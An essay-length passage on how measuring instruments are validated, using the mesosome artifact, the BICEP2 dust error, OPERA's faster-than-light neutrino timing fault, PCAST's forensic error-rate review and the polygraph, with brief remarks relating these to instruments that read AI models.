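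Victor Regnault, a French physicist working in the 1840s, assumed only that a thing has one temperature at a time. Two thermometers of the same type in the same bath should then agree, even if nobody knows the correct reading. If they disagree, at least one is wrong, and the type is not a reliable standard. Chang calls this test comparability.

Regnault found that mercury thermometers made from different kinds of glass could differ by several degrees above 300 °C, even though they agreed at the freezing and boiling points of water. They differed because the glass expands as well as the mercury. Thermometers that measured the pressure of trapped air still agreed closely when he varied the density of the air, so he preferred them.

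Regnault's method depends less on known cases than the others do. It requires no bath of known temperature and almost no theory of heat. But it can only reject instruments. If all air thermometers had been wrong by the same amount, comparing them with one another would not have revealed it.

Chang's answer is successive correction, or epistemic iteration. People first relied on touch, and they trusted early instruments that showed warming and cooling, without a numbered scale, because these mostly agreed with it. Then they used the instruments to correct touch, which can make the same bowl of water feel warm to one hand and cool to the other. Numbered thermometers improved on those instruments, and in the mid-19th century William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, defined temperature in a way that did not depend on any particular substance. He and James Joule then measured how real gases depart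 from ideal behaviour, which let physicists correct the air thermometer too.

The process can start without any known temperatures, but it requires some correct beliefs about hotness. People already roughly agreed that boiling water was hotter than ice, and they were right that hotness was close enough to a single quantity for one number to describe it. Psychologists who measure anxiety or intelligence cannot take that for granted, a problem they discuss under the term "construct validity".

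### Calibration as a model of the instrument

To the philosopher Eran Tal, calibrating an instrument means modeling how the instrument, its target and the surroundings produce a reading, and then using the model to work back from the reading to the target. He denies that calibration is mainly a matter of matching the instrument to a standard. The number on the display describes the instrument, and a claim about the object, such as that its mass is 20 grams give or take 1, is inferred from that number using the model.

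A steel ruler gives a simple example. Steel lengthens by about 12 millionths for each degree of warming, so a one-metre ruler that is 10 degrees warmer than when its maker marked it has grown by:

**0.000012 × 1,000 mm × 10 = 0.12 mm**

Its marks are now slightly too far apart, so anything it measures as one metre is really 0.12 millimetres longer. Tal's own example is a caliper, a tool with adjustable jaws for measuring width. Users can set it with metal blocks of known width, but they get a more accurate result if they also allow for temperature and how roughly the jaws touch the object.

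Even the best standard may need this treatment. Until 2019, one metal cylinder near Paris defined the kilogram, so by definition its mass could not change. When metrologists, the scientists who maintain such standards, compared it with other prototypes, they found that the masses had drifted relative to one another. They suspected that the cylinder had gained or lost material. Because they had no more accurate standard to check it against, they had to rely on comparisons among the prototypes and on what they knew about how metal wears and gets dirty.

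Tal holds that measurements can be trusted when different instruments, each with its own model, give consistent results. Boyd agrees that models matter but worries that consistency is too weak a test, because models can agree with each other whatever the world is like, particularly if they share assumptions. Boyd therefore insists that measurements also need a causal connection to what they measure, and points out that people who use a caliper still need metal blocks to calibrate it.

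Tal's approach fits LIGO well, since its physicists relied on a model to relate a push on a mirror to the effect of a gravitational wave. The approach works as long as people accept the model, but Weber disputed the model of his own detector. In 1970 he suggested that a bar might store energy that a gravitational wave could release, making the detector far more sensitive than anyone had calculated. Drever tested the idea by sending pulses too weak to detect into his own bar for two months, and none became detectable. This made hidden amplification much less likely, but Weber could still have replied that only a real gravitational wave would release the energy.

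## Instrument artifacts mistaken for discoveries

Physicists had reason to doubt Weber early on because nobody else could detect the gravitational waves he reported. A false discovery is harder to catch when the result can be repeated. Microbiologists saw the same membrane structures in bacteria for decades. Cosmologists found the same pattern in each half of their sky data. Particle physicists timed neutrinos that seemed to travel faster than light, and got the same result after changing the beam. All three groups drew the wrong conclusion because each repetition kept the source of the error.

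### Mesosomes

An electron microscope works in a vacuum, so biologists have to prepare a bacterium before they can look inside it. In the 1950s and 1960s, they usually fixed the cell (killed and hardened it) with a chemical such as osmium tetroxide, then dried it, set it in plastic and cut it into very thin slices. In 1953 George Chapman and James Hillier saw dense bodies near the edge of bacteria they had prepared this way. Sharper pictures showed a bag of folded membrane attached to the cell membrane, and in 1960 Philip Fitz-James named it the mesosome.

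Biologists had good reasons to think mesosomes were real. The structures had a distinct shape, appeared in most cells of some species, and were often beside the wall that forms when a bacterium divides. In *Factors Influencing the Frequency of Mesosomes Observed in Fixed and Unfixed Cells* (1974), Higgins and Daneo-Moore list the functions that biologists had proposed for mesosomes, including energy production, DNA replication, secretion and spore formation. Most of these proposals were based on the location and number of mesosomes, because nobody had found an enzyme that occurred only in them.

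In 1963 François Jacob and colleagues proposed that a bacterium separates its two copies of DNA by attaching both to a membrane that grows between them. Mesosomes seemed to provide the attachment this theory required, because in many pictures a mesosome touched the DNA. But Nanninga (2023) recalls in *Molecular Cytology of 'Little Animals'* that electron micrographs had helped to inspire the theory, so its fit with the micrographs was weaker support than it looked.

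Around 1967, Nanne Nanninga, a microscopist in Amsterdam, began using a different preparation called freeze-fracturing, in which a biologist freezes living cells, cracks them open in a vacuum and makes a metal replica of the broken surface. Other researchers had found that yeast frozen for this purpose could grow again after thawing, which suggested that freezing did little damage. Nanninga found hardly any mesosomes in bacteria frozen alive, but he did find them in bacteria treated with osmium tetroxide before freezing. He used the same species, microscope and replica method both times, so the chemical was the likely cause of the mesosomes.

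Conference audiences reacted with disbelief and sometimes open hostility. Nanninga ended a 1971 paper by advising only that "some care is needed" in interpreting chemically fixed cells, and now admits to softening a stronger opinion.

Higgins and Daneo-Moore repeated the comparison on another species and saw mesosomes in about 72% of cells fixed with glutaraldehyde, another common fixative, but in only about 5% of unfixed ones. This agreed with Nanninga's observation, yet they concluded that mesosomes were real. They suggested that in unfixed cells the crack usually runs straight through a mesosome, leaving nothing recognisable, while in fixed cells the crack runs along its surface. When they added glycerol to chilled, unfixed cells before freezing, the share with visible mesosomes rose to about 50%.

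The glycerol experiment couldn't settle the matter, because glycerol might have produced the mesosomes instead of revealing them. The researchers reported another difficulty with their explanation. If glycerol and fixatives change how membranes crack, the cell's ordinary membrane should have cracked differently too, but it didn't. They supposed that mesosome membrane reacts differently.

They also tested Nanninga's suggestion that a fixative might cause a dying cell to make membrane in a disordered way. Both fixatives stopped the cell from making DNA, RNA and protein, so it was probably not growing mesosomes during preparation. But a fixative could still buckle existing membrane.

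In 1975 a long review still described mesosomes as organelles in its title. Opinion turned over the next few years, as biochemists found few differences between supposed mesosome material and ordinary membrane, and other microscopists showed how much the structures depended on the fixative. In *Electron microscopy of frozen-hydrated bacteria*, Dubochet, McDowall and colleagues (1983) examined thin slices of frozen bacteria prepared without fixative, stain or drying. They confirmed that mesosomes were artifacts, which appeared in large numbers during osmium fixation. The confirmation came 30 years after the first pictures and 14 years after Nanninga first raised the possibility in print.

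Biologists have also mistaken a real structure for an artifact. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Cell Biology* (2019) describes how George Palade and Albert Claude argued in 1949 that the Golgi apparatus, a set of membranes inside animal and plant cells, was an artifact of staining. They had made similar shapes by adding osmium to egg white. Palade remained sceptical for 15 years, until researchers in his laboratory found that many new proteins pass through the Golgi apparatus on their way out of the cell. Making similar shapes with a chemical does not prove that the chemical made the ones seen in cells. Nanninga's comparison was more informative because it showed what happened without the chemical.

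Some bacteria may nevertheless contain such folds. Afonso, Botting and colleagues (2026), in *Ultrastructure Analysis by Cryo-Electron Tomography Revealed Mesosomes in the Gram-negative Delftia acidovorans*, found mesosome-like folds in about 35% of the cells they examined, using rapid freezing and no chemical fixative. *Delftia acidovorans* is a different kind of bacterium from the ones in which mesosomes became famous, so the finding doesn't show that the folds in the old pictures were real.

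### Why microbiologists changed their minds

Philosophers have argued about mesosomes since 1993, when Nicolas Rasmussen used them against the idea of robustness. A result is robust if several independent methods produce it, as in Hacking's argument about different microscopes. Rasmussen pointed out that microscopists had spent 15 years collecting support for mesosomes from specimens prepared in various ways. He thought that local matters such as competing research programmes and the enthusiasm of people promoting new techniques decided the outcome. According to Culp's *Defending Robustness* (1994), he thought the episode resembled Weber's, with an equally obvious experimenters' regress.

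Sylvia Culp thinks Rasmussen did not read far enough. In *Defending Robustness*, she argues that the more robust body of data ultimately counted against mesosomes, and that microscopists rejected them for this reason. Rasmussen replied in 2001 that a principle like robustness is too vague to justify anything, because scientists keep changing what they count as agreement.

Hudson (1999), in *Mesosomes*, also rejects robustness but thinks the microbiologists reasoned soundly. On Hudson's account, they asked whether each method was a reliable process for showing what is in a cell, then believed the results of the reliable ones. When Rasmussen later criticized the use of such history in philosophy, Hudson defended it in *Mesosomes and Scientific Methodology* (2003).

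Hudson's account seems to fit the argument of the early 1970s best. Higgins and Daneo-Moore agreed with Nanninga about how rarely mesosomes appeared in unfixed cells, but disagreed about whether freeze-fracturing could show them. Counting how many methods supported mesosomes would not have helped much then, because many of those methods included chemical fixation and so were not independent. Culp's point applies better to the later evidence, in which biochemistry and several kinds of microscopy agreed. Rasmussen is right that there was no rule in 1970 for deciding which methods to count as independent, but it doesn't follow that enthusiasm decided the matter.

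### BICEP2 and the dust

BICEP2 was a small telescope at the South Pole that measured the cosmic microwave background, the faint light left over from the early universe. This light is slightly polarised, meaning that its waves vibrate more in one direction than in others. Cosmologists divide the pattern of directions across the sky into E-modes and B-modes, and only B-modes have a curl. Gravitational waves from inflation could produce B-modes, but variations in the density of the early universe could not do so directly. Inflation is a burst of extremely fast expansion that many cosmologists think took place in the universe's first fraction of a second.

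In March 2014 the BICEP2 team announced it had found B-modes. Cosmologists express the strength of the signal as r, the ratio of gravitational waves to density variations. The team estimated r at 0.20 and rejected a value of zero at seven standard deviations, according to *New minimal supersymmetric SO(10) GUT phenomenology and its cosmological implications* (2015).

The measurement was very good. *BICEP2 II* (2014) describes 500 detectors that spent three years on a patch covering about 1% of the sky and produced the deepest polarisation maps anyone had made at that scale. The team also looked hard for faults in the telescope. It split the data in two, for example by date or by detector, made a map from each half, and subtracted one map from the other:

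**(sky + noise₁) − (sky + noise₂) = noise₁ − noise₂**

If some of the detectors had created the pattern, or if it had appeared only in some months, part of it would have survived the subtraction. Only noise was left, so the pattern came from the sky. But the sky term includes everything between the telescope and the early universe, and the subtraction cancels all of it, whatever the source. Gravitational waves and a nearer source would both have passed this test, so passing had a likelihood ratio of 1 between them in the odds formula. Planting signals would not have helped either, because even if a telescope recovers an artificial gravitational-wave pattern perfectly, the real pattern it detects may still have another source.

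The other source was dust in the Milky Way. Dust grains tend to line up with the galaxy's magnetic field, so the light they give off is polarised and can contain B-modes. The team knew this, but had no good map of polarised dust in its patch of sky. *BICEP2 I* (2014) relied instead on models, which predicted a dust signal at least five times too weak to explain the result.

Many experts found the announcement convincing. *Inflation and String Theory* (2014), a book on the theory, called the evidence strong but said that a second experiment needed to confirm it on a different part of the sky. That check could have failed to expose the mistake, because there is dust in every direction and a second telescope might have found B-modes too. Gravitational waves from inflation should be about equally strong everywhere, so the check would have exposed the mistake only if the second signal was clearly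 stronger or weaker than the first.

Comparing frequencies was a better check. In the units cosmologists use, a pattern in the microwave background has the same strength at every frequency, while polarised dust is about 25 times stronger at 353 gigahertz than at 150. BICEP2 had observed only at 150. The European satellite Planck had mapped polarisation over the whole sky at seven frequencies up to 353, but much less deeply. By May, *A joint analysis of Planck and BICEP2 B modes including dust polarization* (2014) had refitted the published results with dust included. The fit favoured no gravitational waves and put r below 0.11.

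The two teams then combined their data. The BICEP2 pattern at 150 gigahertz matched Planck's dust-dominated map at 353 gigahertz well enough for dust to explain the entire excess, as *Prospects for next generation Cosmic Microwave Background experiments* (2018) recounts. A pattern produced by gravitational waves should have had little in common with that map. *A Joint Analysis of BICEP2/Keck Array and Planck Data* (2015) reported strong evidence for dust, no significant evidence for gravitational waves, and an upper limit on r of 0.12 at 95% confidence.

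The correction took about eleven months and did not invalidate BICEP2's measurement. The joint analysis also detected, at seven standard deviations, fainter B-modes produced when galaxies and other matter bend light from the early universe on its way to Earth. In 2021 the BICEP and Keck teams, by then observing at several frequencies, lowered the upper limit on r to 0.036, less than a fifth of the original estimate.

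### OPERA's early neutrinos

Neutrinos are particles that pass through rock almost unhindered. CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, sent beams of them 730 kilometres through the Earth's crust to OPERA, a detector under the Gran Sasso mountain in Italy. Light would cover that distance in about 2.4 thousandths of a second. In September 2011 the OPERA team reported that the neutrinos had arrived 60.7 nanoseconds (billionths of a second) sooner than light would have. This would mean they had travelled faster than light by about 1 part in 40,000, which relativity does not allow.

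Few physicists accepted this outright, but many took it seriously. *The Phantom of the OPERA* (2011) counted more than a hundred papers on the anomaly within about two months. An earlier American experiment, MINOS, had also measured neutrinos arriving 126 nanoseconds early, but with errors so large that the result was compatible with the speed of light. Theoretical objections didn't settle the question either. In *Resolution of 8 inconsistencies with the OPERA result on superluminal neutrinos*, Ehrlich (2011) offered a way around eight of them.

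OPERA's statistics were also excellent. The team had used over 16,000 neutrinos, and gave a statistical error of 6.9 nanoseconds and a systematic one of 7.4. Combining them gives:

**√(6.9² + 7.4²) ≈ 10.1 nanoseconds, and 60.7 ÷ 10.1 ≈ 6 standard deviations**

Random scatter would produce such a large excess about once in a billion tries. That estimate accounts only for the errors the team had thought of. Measuring more neutrinos reduces random scatter but does not correct a clock that is wrong by 60 nanoseconds. With four times as many neutrinos, the statistical error would have halved and the same false result would have reached 7.4 standard deviations.

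Critics first suspected the beam. CERN's pulses were much longer than 60 nanoseconds, so the team could not tell when any particular neutrino had set out and had instead compared the overall shape of the pulses leaving CERN with the pattern of arrivals. That autumn CERN sent bunches only about 3 nanoseconds long, which let the team time neutrinos individually. *New Chance for Researches on Lorentz Violation* (2012) describes the result, in which twenty neutrinos still arrived about 60 nanoseconds early. This answered the critics' objection, but the team had timed the new neutrinos with the same clock and cables.

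Timing neutrinos over a shorter distance would have been a better test. *Interpreting OPERA results on superluminal neutrino* (2011) suggested that MINOS or T2K, a Japanese experiment, repeat the measurement, and noted that a much smaller early arrival would rule out many kinds of hidden error. At the speed OPERA had reported, T2K's neutrinos would arrive about 25 nanoseconds early after travelling 295 kilometres, whereas a fixed timing error of OPERA's size would make them appear 60 nanoseconds early over any distance.

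OPERA's own physicists found the faults first, and announced two possible ones in February 2012. A GPS receiver on the surface sent time signals to the underground clock through about 8 kilometres of optical fibre. Somebody had not plugged the fibre in fully, so the signals registered late, the clock ran behind, and neutrinos seemed to arrive about 73 nanoseconds too soon. The clock's oscillator was also ticking slightly too fast, which made them seem about 15 nanoseconds late on average. Together:

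**73 − 15 = 58 nanoseconds early**

To find out when the trouble had started, physicists used cosmic-ray particles that had passed through both OPERA and a neighbouring detector, LVD. From about 300 of these events, they found that OPERA's timing had shifted by about 73 nanoseconds relative to LVD's from August 2008 to December 2011. This comparison did not rely on CERN's beam or on any assumption about the speed of neutrinos.

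*Measurement of the neutrino velocity with the ICARUS detector* (2012) reported results from a second detector in the same beam, with its own timing. The few neutrinos it detected from the short bunches arrived when light would have. The final version of OPERA's paper, *Measurement of the neutrino velocity with the OPERA detector* (2011), reduced the early arrival to 6.5 nanoseconds, less than the measurement error. CERN then provided another two weeks of short bunches in May 2012, and OPERA, with improved timing, measured a difference of 0.6 nanoseconds from light's arrival time, with a systematic error of 3 nanoseconds. The public claim lasted five months, although the fault had affected the data for over three years.

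### Which control catches which error

Of the three errors, one arose before the measurement, one between the instrument and its target, and one in the equipment that recorded the result.

| Error | Case | What repetition left in place | Control that exposes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preparation | Mesosomes | The chemical fixative | Prepare the same target without the suspect step |
| Background | BICEP2 | Dust in front of the early universe | Measure something on which the two sources differ, such as strength at another frequency |
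| Timing | OPERA | The loose fibre and the fast clock | Time the same event with a separate clock |

These controls are not interchangeable. A second clock would not have revealed the dust, and a second telescope at 150 gigahertz might have detected the same dust. Researchers therefore need some idea of what might be wrong before they can choose a control, and the same is true of artifacts in tools that read AI models.

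The physicists corrected their mistakes faster, partly because both sides had accepted the controls in advance. Hardly anyone doubted that Planck could detect dust or that two clocks in one laboratory should agree. Microbiologists had not agreed beforehand that freezing was a reliable control, so they could blame the method when Nanninga's control produced an unwelcome result.

Even a known artifact may carry some information. *Diaphorin, a Polyketide Produced by a Bacterial Symbiont* reports that mesosome-like structures were common in bacteria treated with a toxic compound and inconspicuous in untreated ones. Researchers have seen the same thing with antibiotics and think it indicates changes in the cell membrane. Preparation may still produce the structures, but how often they form seems to depend partly on the cell's condition beforehand.

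## Forensic matching and the demand for measured error rates

Microbiologists took about 30 years to agree that mesosomes were artifacts, but fingerprint examiners testified in court for about a century before anyone ran a large test of how often they were wrong. They could go untested for so long partly because a trial rarely reveals whether a match was correct. If an examiner wrongly matches a print to a suspect and the jury convicts, the case looks like a success for the method.

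Fingerprint comparison is one of several methods that forensic scientists call feature comparison. An examiner compares a mark from a crime scene, often partial or smudged, with a clean print from a suspect, and judges whether the same finger made both. Firearms examiners make the same kind of judgement about the tiny scratches and dents that a gun leaves on bullets and cartridge cases, and some dentists make it about bite marks. Computers can suggest candidates from a database, but a person makes the final judgement, choosing which features to compare and deciding how much similarity is enough.

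In September 2016 the US President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST) published *Forensic Science in Criminal Courts*. Its members had reviewed more than 2,000 papers to find out which matching methods anyone had shown to work.

### How errors stayed hidden

As late as 1984, a US Justice Department publication called fingerprinting infallible. Examiners commonly told courts that the method always gave the right answer when applied correctly. By that reasoning, any mistake was the examiner's, and the method's own error rate was zero no matter how many mistakes examiners made.

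A former head of the FBI's fingerprint unit testified to an error rate of 1 in 11 million, because the FBI had made 11 million identifications in 11 years and knew of one mistake. As PCAST pointed out, this assumes that every mistake had been discovered. Mock jurors in one study estimated the rate of false fingerprint matches at 1 in 5.5 million, so real jurors may well have believed such figures.

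Firearms examiners had a written standard, but it was circular. Their professional association allowed them to declare a match when two marks were in "sufficient agreement", which meant agreement so close that it was a "practical impossibility" for a different tool to have made the mark. When PCAST raised the circularity with the FBI Laboratory, the laboratory replied by defining practical impossibility as the certainty that exists when there is sufficient agreement.

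DNA analysis provided an independent way to check old cases. By 2016 it had exonerated 342 people in the United States, many of whom had been convicted partly on faulty forensic testimony. The FBI also used DNA to recheck hairs that its examiners had matched under a microscope in real cases, and reported in 2002 that 11% of the matches were between hairs from different people.

### Foundational validity and validity as applied

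PCAST distinguished between foundational validity and validity as applied. A method has foundational validity if empirical studies show that it is repeatable, reproducible and accurate, at measured levels that suit its intended use. Validity as applied means that a particular examiner used the method reliably in a particular case. The examiner must have done well in tests, and the samples in the studies must resemble the evidence in the case, so a low error rate on clear prints would not justify confidence about a smudged one.

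Many examiners thought that their training and experience already established the first of these. PCAST disagreed, because experience improves people's accuracy only if they find out when they are wrong, and examiners seldom do. In an Australian study, 15 forensic dentists looked at pictures of six injuries and said whether teeth had caused them. The most experienced dentists tended to disagree the most.

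PCAST also did not accept professional consensus as a substitute for measured error rates. Examiners have societies, journals, certificates and codes of ethics, but so do the practitioners of some pseudosciences. When examiners have all learned the same method and none of them knows the correct answers, their agreement is little independent evidence that the method works.

That left testing examiners on cases with known answers. Nobody can inspect the steps inside an examiner's head, so PCAST recommended treating the examiner as a black box. In a black-box study, researchers collect prints or fire guns themselves, so they know the source of every sample. They send pairs of samples to many examiners and score only the answers. Neither the examiners nor anyone they deal with should know which answers are correct. PCAST also wanted researchers to decide in advance how they would analyze the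 results. People with no stake in the outcome should run or oversee the study, and separate groups should repeat it.

The choice of samples matters as much as secrecy. Several older firearms studies gave examiners a set of bullets or cartridge cases and test shots from a few guns, and the right gun was always among them. An examiner could get a perfect score by picking the closest match each time. In real cases the right gun may not be among those tested, and then the closest match is wrong.

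### What the tests found

The table gives PCAST's figures for pairs that came from different sources, excluding cases where the examiner reached no conclusion. The upper bound is the highest error rate compatible with the results at 95% confidence. PCAST thought jurors should hear the upper bound because underestimating the error rate was more dangerous than overestimating it.

| Study | False matches | Best estimate | Upper bound |
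|---|---|---|---|
| Fingerprints, FBI (2011) | 6 of 3,628 | 1 in 604 | 1 in 306 |
| Fingerprints, Miami-Dade police (2014) | 42 of 995 | 1 in 24 | 1 in 18 |
| Firearms, Ames Laboratory (2014) | 22 of 1,443 | 1 in 66 | 1 in 46 |
| Firearms, four studies with the right gun always present | 2 of 10,207 | 1 in 5,103 | 1 in 1,612 |

PCAST concluded that fingerprint comparison had foundational validity, though with a much higher error rate than most jurors would expect. The FBI's test was hard because its researchers searched a database of 58 million prints for close but wrong matches. The 169 examiners each judged about 100 pairs and were far more likely to miss a true match than to declare a false one. *Psychometric Analysis of Forensic Examiner Behavior* (2019) gives their false negative rate as 7.5%.

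In the Miami-Dade study, 35 of the 42 false matches looked like clerical errors, which can still lead to wrongful convictions. Without them, the upper bound on the error rate would have been 1 in 73, but PCAST kept them in because researchers who discard errors after seeing the results can make any method look good.

Firearms comparison fell short because only one study had a suitable design. In that study, the Ames Laboratory, a US Department of Energy laboratory in Iowa, gave 218 examiners 15 independent comparisons each, and the right gun was not always present. The false positive rate was nearly 80 times that of the four older studies.

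PCAST found no suitable black-box studies of bite-mark comparison, and the imperfect studies it did find showed high error rates. In one, certified examiners compared bite marks with the teeth of three people, none of whom had made the mark, and wrongly named one of the three in 17% of cases. PCAST judged bite-mark comparison far from valid and advised against spending much money on improving it.

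### How many clean trials a low error rate needs

An examiner who makes no false matches in a test does not necessarily have an error rate of zero. If the true rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of getting through n of them without an error is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

**(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05**

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so:

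**p ≈ 3 ÷ n**

A clean record in 100 trials therefore shows only that the error rate is probably below 3%. To claim a rate under 1%, a tester needs about 300 clean trials (299 by the exact formula). The rule slightly overstates the bound for very small tests. For ten clean trials it gives 30%, while the exact bound is 26%. The earlier figure of 330,000 clean trials for an AI instrument comes from the same rule.

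The trials also have to be independent, and in the Ames study they were not. Five of the 218 examiners made 20 of the 22 false matches. Each examiner had ten comparisons with the wrong gun, so a study with 300 such comparisons would need 30 examiners. If the researchers had picked 30 of the 218 at random, they would have missed all five about 47% of the time. They might then have announced an error rate below 1% for a profession in which a few people were often wrong.

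### What prosecutors and examiners replied

On the day the report came out, the Justice Department said that PCAST had overlooked numerous published studies that seemed to meet its criteria. According to an addendum (PCAST, 2017), PCAST asked the department and others to name them. Twenty-six respondents cited more than 400 papers, most of which PCAST had already reviewed, and it found no further suitable black-box studies among them. In late December the department told PCAST that it had no studies to add.

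Many forensic organisations agreed that black-box tests were useful but said validity could be established in other ways, though none proposed a method that could do so. A committee on hair and other materials wrote that microscopic hair comparison was not "any less scientific" for lacking a known error rate. Fingerprint specialists compared their work to medicine, where doctors often rely on judgement when evidence is missing. PCAST answered that doctors act for patients who have consented, whereas the law requires expert witnesses to use reliable methods.

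Mark Perlin, who developed software for interpreting mixtures of several people's DNA, went further. He told PCAST that his program did not need empirical testing because it was mathematically impossible for its approach to implicate the wrong person. But his program and a rival had recently given different answers about whether a sample in a New York murder case contained a trace of the defendant's DNA. The mathematics may be sound, but each program also relies on assumptions about how DNA behaves in the laboratory, and only tests can show whether those are right.

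In a later formal statement, the Department of Justice rejected three of the report's premises: that feature comparison belongs to metrology (the science of measurement), that validation requires all of PCAST's design criteria, and that only black-box studies can establish error rates. A separate critique released by the department objected that PCAST had not justified requiring at least two studies and an error rate below 5%. The exact thresholds do look like conventions, but the error rates in the two fingerprint studies differed by a factor of 25, which is a good reason not to rely on a single study.

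Prosecutors had a better argument about second opinions. Kaminar, writing for Texas prosecutors, notes that accredited laboratories usually have procedures for catching an analyst's mistakes, and that the studies did not let a second examiner verify the result. The error rate in practice might therefore be lower. Some evidence supports this. Second examiners in Miami-Dade looked at 15 of the 42 false matches and repeated none of them.

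The Justice Department had gone further and proposed multiplying the two examiners' error rates. That works only if their mistakes are independent, and both may misjudge a difficult pair of prints. The second examiner also often knows what the first one decided. In 2004 an FBI examiner declared with "100 percent certainty" that a print from the Madrid train bombings belonged to Brandon Mayfield, an Oregon man who had nothing to do with the attack. FBI examiners had begun to see details in the crime-scene print that were not there, because they had already seen them in Mayfield's.

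### The later firearms study

The Ames Laboratory and the FBI ran a larger study, partly in response to PCAST. To test accuracy, 173 volunteers made 8,640 comparisons (Chumbley, Morris and colleagues, 2021, *Accuracy, Repeatability, and Reproducibility of Firearm Comparisons Part 1*). The estimated false positive rates were 0.656% for bullets and 0.933% for cartridge cases. Monson, Smith and Peters (2022) published the same rates in a journal article, *Accuracy of comparison decisions by forensic firearms examiners*.

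These rates are lower than the earlier study's 1 in 66, mainly because the researchers included inconclusive answers in the total, whereas PCAST had left them out. By PCAST's method, examiners made 26 false matches in 1,401 conclusive comparisons of cartridge cases from different guns, or 1 in 54. The two studies therefore roughly agree, which provides some of the repetition that PCAST had asked for.

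*A call for open science in forensics* (Albright and Scurich, 2024) lists other problems. Many of the supposedly difficult comparisons were easy because the guns leave visibly different kinds of marks. Examiners who saw the same samples twice often changed their answers. The people who held the full data opposed releasing it for three years, while prosecutors used the summary figures in court. LIGO's critics, by contrast, could download the data and look for mistakes.

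*Shining a Light on Forensic Black-Box Studies* (2022) argues that even a well-designed study cannot give an error rate for a whole profession if examiners choose whether to take part and many do not finish. Examiners who expect to do badly may be less likely to volunteer.

### How to count "inconclusive"

An examiner who cannot decide may answer "inconclusive", which is often the honest answer because some marks carry too little information. But *Inconclusive decisions and error rates in forensic science* (Swofford, Lund and colleagues, 2024) points out that an examiner who always gives this answer will never make an error, even though the answers help no one.

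The bullet comparisons from the later study show how much the counting matters:

| | Match | Inconclusive | Different guns | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bullets from the same gun | 1,076 | 288 | 41 | 1,405 |
| Bullets from different guns | 20 | 1,861 | 961 | 2,842 |

The false positive rate depends on what happens to the 1,861 inconclusive answers in the bottom row:

- If they count as correct, it is 20 ÷ 2,842 = 0.7%.
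- If the researchers leave them out, it is 20 ÷ 981 = 2.0%.
- If they count as errors, it is 1,881 ÷ 2,842 = 66%.

Researchers have defended all three, and various compromises. *Shining a Light on Forensic Black-Box Studies* observes that studies almost always use the first. In *Reply to Kukucka*, Hicklin, Eisenhart and colleagues (2022) object to that description of their handwriting study, because they did not count inconclusive answers as correct when calculating how often examiners were right. Swofford and colleagues at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) think the debate is a mistake, because an inconclusive answer makes no claim about the source and so is neither right nor wrong. They think researchers should publish the whole table.

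The whole table also allows a calculation that a single error rate does not. Swofford and colleagues credit Guyll and colleagues with proposing a likelihood ratio for each answer, meaning how often examiners give it for the same gun divided by how often they give it for different guns:

**match: (1,076 ÷ 1,405) ÷ (20 ÷ 2,842) ≈ 109**

**inconclusive: (288 ÷ 1,405) ÷ (1,861 ÷ 2,842) ≈ 0.31**

In this study, a declared match multiplied the odds that the same gun had fired both bullets by about 109. An inconclusive answer cut those odds to less than a third of what they were before the comparison, so a jury that treated it as no evidence would be unfair to the defendant.

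These ratios apply to real cases only if examiners are as cautious there as they were in the study, where they knew they were being tested. If they had declared a match in one in ten of the comparisons they called inconclusive, the false positive rate would have risen from 0.7% to about 7%. The best way to measure how examiners perform in real cases is to slip test samples into their ordinary casework without telling them, much as LIGO's secret team planted signals. PCAST reported that a laboratory in Houston was already doing this with firearms, but did not think it realistic to require it everywhere yet. Open tests also had a problem. The head of a leading testing company said publicly that "easy tests are favored by the community".

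*Blind testing in firearms*, which reports early results from one such programme, compares an inconclusive answer to the detection limit of a chemical test, below which a laboratory cannot say whether a drug is present. It adds that an inconclusive answer may still indicate a mistake if the sample contained enough information to decide.

### What courts have done since

PCAST left judges to decide what juries should hear. Under the Supreme Court's 1993 *Daubert* decision, US federal judges should ordinarily consider a technique's known or potential error rate, as *Validity of forensic cartridge-case comparisons* explains. But a judge can consider the error rate and still admit the evidence.

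Several courts have cited PCAST when limiting what firearms examiners may say about the source of a bullet or shell casing, according to HSToday. In 2019 the highest court in Washington, D.C. ruled against testifying with complete certainty that a bullet came from a particular gun, in a case that the blog Forensic Science, Statistics & the Law covered. Such rulings limit how confident an examiner may sound, but they do not require a low error rate.

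Courts have sometimes been stricter about DNA software. Before using the software in casework, a laboratory must run its own tests to find the range of samples on which it performs acceptably. *Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (2026) describes US courts excluding results because the samples fell outside that range. This is close to what PCAST meant by validity as applied. The paper also finds a gap between the standards for these tests and laboratory practice, so a laboratory's compliance may reassure a judge more than it should.

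Some judges still do not examine reliability at all. Law360's *Conn. Justices Order New Trial Over Gun Residue Science* reports that in August 2026 the Connecticut Supreme Court reversed a murder conviction because the trial court had refused to hear a challenge to gunshot-residue evidence. The defendant raised the same question about reliability, although gunshot-residue analysis is not a form of feature comparison.

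Canadian courts have admitted firearms comparisons for nearly 100 years, largely on the basis of examiners' own claims that the technique is reliable, according to a forthcoming article by Sara Gordon, a law professor at the University of British Columbia (abstract in Legal Theory Blog, *Gordon on Gatekeeping Forensic Firearms Evidence in Canada*, 2026). Gordon has also studied how Canadian courts treat sniffer dogs and blood-spatter analysis. *Some common forensics techniques aren't as reliable as courts presume* (Loriggio, 2026) reports that the research suggests these techniques, too, are far less reliable than many people presume.

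## What an instrument for motivations would measure

Researchers can be sure which finger a fingerprint came from if they take the print themselves. Mental states are harder to verify. The polygraph is the best-studied attempt to read one with an instrument, and psychologists still disagree about how well it works.

### The polygraph

A polygraph records heart rate, breathing, sweating and other signs of bodily arousal while an examiner asks questions. In the most common version of the test, some questions are about the matter under investigation ("Did you take the file home?"). Others, called comparison questions, are about vaguer past wrongdoing that makes most people uneasy. The examiner expects an innocent person to react more strongly to the comparison questions, and a guilty person to react more strongly to the question about the file.

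Nothing in this procedure measures lying. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), a review of the evidence for the US government, explains that fear of being judged a liar tends to increase arousal, but honest people can feel that fear too. They may react much as liars do if others already suspect them or if they belong to a stigmatised group. The review therefore predicts only modest gains from further work on the technique.

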